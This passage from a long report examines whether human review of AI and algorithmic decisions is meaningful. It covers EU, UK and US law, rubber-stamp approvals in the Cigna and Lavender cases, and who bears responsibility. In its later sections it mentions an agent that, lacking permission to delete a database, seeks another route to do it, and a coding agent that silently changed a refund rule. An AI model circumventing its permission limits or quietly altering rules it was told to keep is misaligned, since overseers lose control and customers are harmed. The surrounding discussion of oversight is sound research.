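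The Act covers overseers' abilities in more detail than how well they use them. Suppose the bank trains Ines and gives her enough time and authority, but she still clicks without reading. A regulator could argue that oversight which catches nothing isn't "effective", but the Act sets no minimum detection rate. Baum and Laux acknowledge that setting one would be hard because there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough".

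The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a stricter view, calling human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). The doctors in the heart-sound trial had most of the abilities on Article 14's list, but they would have failed this test in the first ten cases, when they made the AI's results worse.

The Act also requires little on automation bias. Under Article 14, overseers need only be able to stay aware of it, and awareness may not help much, as the warning given to the European recruiters and bankers suggests. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself, and whether it puts too much of the duty on providers when working conditions also cause the bias.

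A provider or deployer that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, therefore goes too far in complaining that nobody says how anyone will enforce the rule. McClune's other complaint, that nobody says exactly how companies should comply, is fairer, because the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

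An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the lending rules apply, the bank's duties towards a borrower come mainly from the GDPR.

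### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. European regulators had already interpreted "solely" this way, and the Act writes that interpretation into UK law.

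The Act also made it easier to do without a reviewer. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank can now fully automate loan decisions in most cases, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The bank therefore has less reason to pretend that Ines reviews loans, although it could still use her click to avoid those safeguards if nobody looked closely.

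Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that human review has two roles in UK law. This review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also a compliance task. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens during the decision, from human *intervention*, which happens afterwards when someone asks for it.

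The ICO's March draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what meaningful human involvement requires. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change it before it takes effect. They should review every decision, because spot checks leave some people's decisions unreviewed. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. Ines fails this test, but Tom might pass if he has the training and the explanation shows him the relevant data.

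One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing records from an automated clocking-in system. But if the clock runs ten minutes fast, the records will look consistent and the manager will warn someone who arrived on time. To find the error, the manager needs independent evidence, perhaps from asking the employee, but the draft doesn't explicitly require any.

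The draft also doesn't count designing a system as involvement, because design happens before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. If Ruth wrote an automatic test that caught more bad loan decisions than Tom does, her test still wouldn't make the decisions count as human, while Tom's reading might. This makes sense if the aim is to have someone consider each applicant's circumstances, but less sense if the aim is to reduce errors.

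The draft doesn't count applying a simple rule as an automated decision. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and a computer applies that choice, the ICO says the human made the decision. The shop's refund check probably wouldn't count either, for the same reason. But the agent had changed the rule by counting from the order, and Ines had approved the change without reading it. The draft doesn't discuss whether a human has "set" a rule in that situation.

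Parliament wrote a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Ines's click would be enough to keep a decision out of that category, and so would an unused chance to object. For other cases, ministers can make regulations that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. Those regulations could accept clicks like Ines's or rule them out.

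### Practice and Parliament's criticism

Many employers don't seem to realise that they are making automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. An ICO (2026) impact assessment also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings don't show how many people received a wrong decision.

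In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It argued that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The report comes closer than the ICO's draft to requiring independent evidence. Tom would struggle to meet this standard because his view of a loan comes from the software's own explanation. Crick, a scientific adviser to the government writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time they have.

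The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a regulator. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Everyone in the supply chain would have a duty to check for harm, because the committee thinks developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry, says the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

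The ICO's own guidance on automated decisions isn't final either. On 13 November 2026, its report *AdTech 3.0* still described the guidance as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code on AI, and the ICO has also asked companies for evidence about AI agents, including how they log what agents do (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

### California and New York City

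California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its regulations, in force since January 2026, apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

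If Ines approved job applications in California, her click would not meet the legal standard for human review because she analyses nothing. Tom's review could also fall short if he looked only at the software's explanation and ignored a relevant reference letter. If either review fell short, the employer would have to tell applicants about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

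The definition still lets employers avoid the rules, because it doesn't cover a system that advises a genuinely involved reviewer. Earlier drafts also included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the regulator removed this. California's separate civil rights rules for employment do cover systems that facilitate a human decision, so an employer can't avoid those rules by adding a reviewer.

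New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

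If an employer tells its recruiters to weigh a candidate's score equally with the CV and the interview, the tool falls outside the law, even when tired recruiters actually follow the score. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give the score, and the employer decides whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found public audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered.

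The table summarises what a click achieves under each rule, with Ines approving whatever kind of decision the rule covers.

| Rule | Is Ines's click enough? | What follows if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, as regulators interpret it | The organisation needs an exception and usually has to offer human intervention |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, if she lacks the required abilities; unclear if she has them and doesn't use them | The provider or deployer risks a fine |
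| UK general rule | No, under the ICO's draft | The person can comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention |
| UK rule for intelligence services | Yes | Extra rights and limits apply |
| California privacy regulations | No | The business must give notice and often an opt-out or appeal |
| New York City hiring law | No, if she relies only on the score, but the employer judges this itself | The employer needs a bias audit and must notify candidates |

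### Green's objection

Most of these rules assume that a suitable person, given enough authority and information, can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these approaches expected of them. In the research he reviewed, people were poor at judging an algorithm's quality and often overruled it in the wrong cases.

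Green thought such policies could do harm as well as fail to help. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise reject as unreliable or unfair. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in a Wisconsin criminal case objected that the sentencing judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose method is secret. The state's supreme court allowed such scores as long as they didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits. The court accepted the secret score partly because the judge had discretion, although nobody had to show that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

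Green would put the burden of proof on institutions. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The AI Act requires public bodies and some private ones, including banks that assess credit, to describe their human oversight measures before they use a high-risk system. They don't have to show that those measures catch errors. The Joint Committee's proposal for prior approval could let a regulator ask for such evidence, depending on how Parliament wrote the law.

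The evidence needn't be difficult to provide. Like the shop, the bank could test its reviewers with planted errors, as long as none reached customers. If Ruth caught 60 out of 100 wrong recommendations, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish her from Ines.

Requiring proof of excellent oversight before a system can be used could preserve something worse, because officials working without an algorithm also make mistakes and rarely have to prove that they are any good. It would be fairer to compare the system with the decisions people would otherwise receive. Green's proposal allows this, since an agency could use that comparison to justify the algorithm. His proposal for democratic approval is harder to apply to a private bank, where a regulator would probably have to give the approval.

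### Reasons to keep a person anyway

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against assuming that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. But they also list nine roles that a person might have, only some of which involve correcting mistakes. So even if people are bad at catching an algorithm's errors, a government has reason to hesitate before removing them and keeping the algorithm.

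| Role | What the person is there to do | Could Ines do it with a click? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | No |
| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system fails | No, unless she notices the failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Ensure that the system treats people with respect | Hardly |
| Accountability | Be someone who can answer for the result | In name |
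| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has attended to them | In appearance |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | Yes |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No |

The dignitary and interface roles offer the best reasons to keep a person whose error rate is no better than the machine's. Someone whose benefits have stopped may want to explain to a person why they missed an appointment. A caseworker can listen, ask a question the form left out, and explain what to do next. A right to human intervention after an automated decision can provide some of this, but only for people who know about it and have the energy to use it.

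The delay caused by human review can be valuable even if the reviewers catch nothing. Suppose a fault causes a benefits office to prepare 50,000 wrong letters demanding repayment. A fully automated system could send them all overnight. If ten caseworkers have to approve the letters and each can get through 60 a day, only 6,000 will have gone out after ten working days, and by then complaints may have exposed the fault. But the delay would also hold up correct payments, and limiting how many letters the system sends each day would achieve much the same without reviewers.

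These roles can also conflict. A caseworker who spends half an hour listening to one applicant has less time to check the next ten files, and one whose job is to keep the queue moving can't easily slow it down. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want lawmakers to specify the role of a person in the loop and design the rule around it. An office that keeps its caseworkers to listen to applicants should give them time for conversations, and shouldn't tell applicants that someone has checked the algorithm's work.

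## Who is responsible for an approval given without understanding?

An office whose reviewers catch few errors may still want someone who can answer for the result. Whether it's fair to blame that person depends on what they could have known and done. In three recent cases outside software, people reportedly put their names to decisions or documents they hadn't properly checked.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

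In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American insurer Cigna uses to compare a patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment on the bill. If Cigna's list doesn't pair the two, the system marks the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signs the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

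Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. A doctor could have learned more by opening the file, but hardly had time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

One denial was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he had needed the test to find out. An outside reviewer found the test justified seven months after it was done, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

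Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment. In a lawsuit brought by patients, its lawyers disputed the 1.2-second figure and said that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Even on Cigna's account, the doctors seem to have looked at much the same information as the system.

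The patients argue that their policies promised a decision "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that its doctors used the system, so a medical director did decide. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, finding that the policy's plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge was ruling only on whether the case could continue, so the allegations remain unproven. He also dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves, because they hadn't identified policy terms that entitled them to the money.

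Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. The named defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed.

### Twenty seconds a target

Mistaken approvals can also kill people. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described how the army chose targets early in the war in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people as possible targets.

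One senior officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officer checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check couldn't catch a common error, where a Hamas member had given his phone to a son or brother. Officers could have examined the raw intelligence, but the army reportedly didn't require it for junior militants.

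According to these officers, the army tested Lavender about two weeks into the war by checking several hundred of its targets by hand. About 90 per cent were correct, and the army then authorised Lavender for general use. At that accuracy rate, an officer who approved 50 targets had about a 99.5 per cent chance of approving at least one wrong one, if the errors were independent. The officers didn't know which people Lavender had marked wrongly, but they could be almost certain that there were some.

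The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. It has also called Lavender "simply a database", as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and approximations.

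RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims about Lavender unless the military opens its systems to them. Later reporting in the NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, adds to the evidence that automation let the army quickly produce targets, including low-level militants, but it doesn't establish how carefully officers checked those targets.

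### Court decisions that didn't exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of lawyers filing invented citations, a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief for a passenger suing an airline. The brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief.

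LoDuca had the complete draft but read it mainly for flow and grammar, and relied on Schwartz for the research. The two had weeks to prepare, and either could have looked up a citation in a few minutes. When the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the cases, LoDuca and Schwartz filed what they presented as copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Schwartz said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases.

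In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

Some courts have since become stricter. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case after one of them added false citations from ChatGPT and the other two didn't check them. She also reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases worldwide involving false AI-generated citations.

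### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

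One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested to the operators that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had misled them.

The lawyers in *Mata* controlled the brief, had plenty of time and could consult a source independent of ChatGPT, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. A Cigna doctor with tens of thousands of claims to clear in a month had much less control over the outcome, and the Lavender officers reportedly had instructions that made a proper check unnecessary. But nobody seems to have blamed these approvers in place of their institutions. The patients are suing Cigna, and most criticism of Lavender is directed at the Israeli military.

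Many cases fall somewhere in between. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but Uber had designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse.

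### What signing is for

One view is that anyone who approves a piece of work accepts responsibility for it, whether or not they checked it. The threat of blame gives them a reason to check. American federal courts use a version of this rule, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry.

The incentive works better for some approvers than for others. Let *p* be the chance that an output is bad, *d* the chance that checking would reveal this, *s* the chance that somebody would otherwise discover the mistake and trace it to the approver, *L* the penalty and *c* the cost of checking. A purely self-interested approver will check if

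*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 2 per cent of outputs are bad, and a check takes five minutes and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones. In court, opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, so *s* might be 90 per cent. To make the check worthwhile, the penalty then only needs to be equivalent to about six hours of the approver's work. If *s* is 5 per cent, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, the penalty needs to be equivalent to about 104 hours. If the only check an officer makes can't reveal that Lavender has marked the wrong man, *d* is zero for that error, and no penalty would make the check worthwhile.

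The growing database of invented citations suggests that even lawyers sometimes fail to check citations despite the threat of penalties. This evidence is weak, though, because many more lawyers now use AI, and the database leaves out those who check their citations. Harsh penalties can also lead approvers to reject good work to protect themselves.

People who see a signature also assume that someone has checked the work. Ines may not have been able to spot the wrong date in the online shop's refund rule in the few minutes she had. But she knew she hadn't read the code, and her approval suggested to everyone else that she had. It seems fair to hold her responsible for that false assurance, even if she couldn't have caught the error. She could have refused to approve the change or told her manager she couldn't judge it, though this is harder to ask of someone who could lose her job for it.

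### Who designed the step?

Another view is that responsibility should match a person's knowledge and power. If Ines had only six minutes for each change, most of the responsibility would move to the manager who set that workload. This view fits the tracing condition for meaningful control, which requires someone who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

Cigna's decision to have doctors sign denials in bulk mattered more than any one doctor's carelessness. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many bills were for about that much, so paying them was often cheaper. Signing in bulk made it worthwhile to deny them. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected to deny over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135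 per claim. Much of that saving would have disappeared if doctors had read every file.

The same reasoning applies to Lavender if the officers' account is accurate. Somebody senior saw the sample with 10 per cent errors, judged the rate acceptable and dropped the requirement to look at the underlying evidence. An officer reviewing targets one at a time then had little chance of correcting that decision.

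But this view can excuse approvers too easily. The more junior officers also knew about the errors, and people are still responsible for taking part in something that someone more powerful arranged. The view can also reward ignorance, because if knowledge brings responsibility, a manager has a reason not to find out how many faults the reviewers miss. To prevent this, we have to hold people responsible for what they *should* have known, as courts do in negligence cases. A manager who gives reviewers six minutes per change ought to find out what they can catch in that time.

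### A gap or an abundance?

Sometimes nobody has both the knowledge and the power that responsibility requires. *The Responsibility Gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) argues that this happens with machines that learn from experience. Their makers can't fully predict what they will do, and their users can't fully control them, so it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for any harm they cause. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

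The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks there are usually too many responsible people rather than too few. He develops this idea with Baum and colleagues in their account of people who set limits on AI agents in advance. They distinguish being *answerable* for a harm from being *to blame* for it. An answerable person owes the people affected an explanation, and blame follows only if the explanation fails. The explanation might justify what the person did, or admit a fault but show why blaming them would be unfair. They call this answerability *strict* because it doesn't depend on fault.

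They argue that someone who puts an AI agent to work has a duty to guard against the harms that their role makes them responsible for preventing, just as a driver has a duty to guard against collisions and a surgeon against harm during operations. In their example, the research leader's email agent might send a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, even though she had given it sensible instructions and checked its work regularly. She couldn't have foreseen that particular message. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say she isn't answerable, because she had no opportunity in that situation to respond to the reasons against the harm. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she decided what precautions to take.

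The company that provided the agent may be answerable too, if the agent didn't follow the leader's instructions. Baum and colleagues write that "responsibility is not a pie": one person's share doesn't shrink when another person is also responsible, so the leader and the provider can each be fully answerable.

This approach is useful for approvals because it means asking Ines to explain herself before deciding whether to blame her. If she says she had six minutes and no copy of the refund policy, the shop has learned something about how it set up the step, and her manager has to explain that next. If she had an hour and the policy on her desk, she doesn't have that excuse.

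It doesn't fully close the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow, who asked whether anybody could fairly be held responsible in a stronger sense. The philosopher John Danaher calls one version of the problem a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody deserves it. A family whose house was bombed because of a phone number may get ten explanations and still feel that nobody has been held responsible. Baum and colleagues also leave open who must pay compensation, and they don't cover systems in which several agents work for several people. When everyone owes an answer, they can also spend years blaming one another, so a court or another authority may have to decide who answers first.

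### Humanwashing

Before anything goes wrong, the person in the loop can also serve to reassure people. Wilson and colleagues warn against this *humanwashing*. They count a system as a likely case if it makes decisions and the person in the loop has no evident effect on them. Like Green's proposal for government algorithms, this test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that having a person there is a benefit.

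If the patients' allegations are true, Cigna's doctors signed denial letters without considering the patients' cases, although a doctor's signature implies that they had. The officers' account of Lavender also contrasts with a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander said of a similar system that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". He may have been sincere, since a human did take the decision in the sense of having to approve it.

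Humanwashing can rely entirely on true statements. Ines's employer could tell its customers that a person approves every change to its software, and most of them would assume that this person understands the changes. Baum and colleagues warn that written limits and inspection records can also end up being only for show if nobody uses them to change what the agent does.

Other rules besides Article 22 of the GDPR can encourage the practice. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which did not cover systems in which a human played a role.

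If a reviewer approves an AI system's work without understanding it and the system then fails, the reviewer can end up in the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Green warned of a similar risk for officials who oversee algorithms.

### When nobody signs

StrongDM banned human review of the code its software factory produced, so there was no reviewer to blame if something went wrong. If its security software had let an intruder in, responsibility might have fallen on the three engineers who designed the factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers all three and concludes that the law gives no clear answer, because existing rules are based on the assumption that someone looked at the work.

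The views above point to different people. The table applies them to Ines's approval and to a factory without reviewers.

| View | Faulty change approved by Ines | Faulty code from the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Signing means accepting responsibility | Ines | Whoever approved the release or the ban on review |
| Responsibility follows knowledge and power | Mainly the manager who set her workload | Mainly the people who chose the tests and the passing score |
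| There may be a gap | Perhaps nobody, if everyone acted reasonably | Perhaps nobody, if the tests were reasonable and the fault unforeseeable |
| Many people are answerable | Ines, her manager and the agent's provider | The engineers, the seller and the model's provider |

Responsibility is in some ways easier to assign in the factory. It has no approver who could be blamed for harm instead of the people who designed the process. Those people have put their decision not to review code in writing, and they would have to defend it with evidence about how well their tests work.

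The law may also leave a smaller gap than the Stanford analysis suggests, at least for consumers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could travel to a family funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay, without needing to find an employee who had approved the answer. Similarly, the online shop owes its customers the refunds it promised, regardless of who wrote the code.

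The EU is also extending strict product liability to software, under a directive that covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by defective software won't have to prove that anyone was careless, so it will matter less whether a human read the code. The seller can't exclude this liability by contract. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and loss of personal data, and it protects individuals, not companies.

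Companies that buy from a software factory depend more on their contracts. According to the Stanford analysis, sellers still use decades-old disclaimers that provide software "as is" and limit what the seller must pay. Lawyers wrote these terms for code that people had written and reviewed, but the terms now cover code that no person has seen.

Telling customers how the software was made may not help them much. A seller could truthfully say that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it against imitations of real services, and that it scored above the seller's threshold. But the buyer would have no industry standard for judging whether the score was good enough and no established method for auditing it.

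Sellers could instead promise a result, such as a minimum score on an agreed set of tests, and pay if the software fell short. According to the Stanford analysis, nobody has offered such a warranty. Insurers don't know how to price the risk, and investors might see the warranty as taking on liability voluntarily. So a business that buys unreviewed software "as is" carries much of the risk, and it may not know that nobody read the code.

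## How can review be arranged so that the reviewer can judge?

The online shop could have sent Ines fewer changes, given her the refund policy to check them against, or found out how many faults she was missing. Researchers and companies have proposed all of these remedies but tested few of them.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that people who approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones discipline slips, and eventually somebody misses a real emergency. Brandwine gave no figures, though Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

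The usual remedy is to ask people to make fewer but bigger decisions. Automated checks handle routine actions, and a person reviews the plan, the finished work and any irreversible step. Mitchell and colleagues list several versions of this among ways to support overseers. For example, a company can specify what an agent may do without approval, or let it finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together.

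Amazon relies heavily on such limits. Brandwine describes fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Amazon also uses human approval. AWS, its cloud-computing business, advises customers to require a person's approval for pull requests. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after outages cost it orders. Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and blamed that one on an engineer who followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

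These positions are compatible if the senior engineers see few enough changes to study each one. Amazon also has a commercial interest here because it sells AI agents. According to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, one of these agents interviews job candidates by voice with no human in the loop.

Which decisions people are given also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared an AI system with hired raters at judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, and the raters, by majority vote, 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' answers for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

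This arrangement can't catch confident mistakes. The AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and roughly 125 of those were outside the 280, so no person would have looked at them. The agent that misread the shop's refund rule might have been just as confident.

Reviewing plans has a similar weakness. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than permission prompts, which suggests that they engage with the plans. But the agent's plan for the refund code could have been to simplify the date check without changing the rule, and Ines would have been right to approve it. The agent made its mistake later, when it wrote the code, so someone or something still has to compare the finished work with the plan.

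### Limits set in advance

A person can also make the important decisions before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues call the result a *normative agenda*. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The shop might tell its coding agent to tidy the code without changing what customers are owed, explain that customers are meant to have 30 days with the goods, and require it to stop before editing any date in the refund code.

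Reading a record of many actions can reveal problems that approving them one at a time would not. Suppose the research leader's email agent declines several meetings in a week, each time because the slot is taken. Most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would have approved every refusal, but she cares about supervising her students and objects to the pattern. She sees it only when she reads the week's record, and she then changes the agent's instructions. Baum and colleagues expect her to keep reading the record and revising the instructions, because each inspection can reveal something she cared about but hadn't written down.

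Baum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can foresee every case, but say the agenda doesn't have to be complete as long as the person can revise it. She can also test a draft on simulated cases and tell the agent to hand back anything unfamiliar or uncertain.

Handing cases back works only if something recognises that a case is unusual. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov's team in which language models did well on clearly presented ethical problems but struggled to pick out what mattered morally in messier situations. The shop's agent hadn't detected that it had misread the refund rule, so an instruction to stop before changing the rule wouldn't have helped. Locking the refund files would have helped, because a lock works even when the agent has misread the rule, but it would also block harmless tidying.

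Revising the instructions also comes too late for the first person harmed. If the email agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, better instructions can protect only later manuscripts.

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account rather than experimental evidence. The closest experiment, Yan's, is discouraging because participants who set rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than those who reviewed each action. Someone also has to read the agent's records regularly, and Baum and colleagues warn that a person without support will fail at this. They are firm that people shouldn't use an agent for high-risk work if it can't be relied on to follow an agenda.

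Brandwine has noticed that an agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it. He says Amazon gets much better results when it gives the agent a reason, telling it that deleting the database would disrupt a live service.

### Evidence from outside the system

An AI reviewer that sees only the code can judge whether the code makes sense, but not whether it does what anyone wanted. Zietsman (2026) calls this kind of review circular and recommends *executable specifications*. These are examples of the required behaviour that a computer can run, such as Ruth's test with the late parcel.

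Zietsman ran three small experiments with planted faults. In the first, Claude found five textbook programming mistakes every time. The later experiments used code that broke an industry-specific rule, which a reader might not be able to work out from the code. In the last one, four AI tools each reviewed five faulty pieces of code five times. The table gives the number of reviews in which each tool found the fault.

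| What the faulty code handled | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digits in ships' numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aircraft code had swapped the reserves for jets and piston-engined planes. In all five reviews, Claude confidently presented the swapped figures as the official ones. A panel in which any tool could block a change would have stopped four of the five faults, compared with three for Claude alone. This supports Monperrus's advice to use different models, but only partly, because all the tools lacked knowledge of the rule about diagnosis codes.

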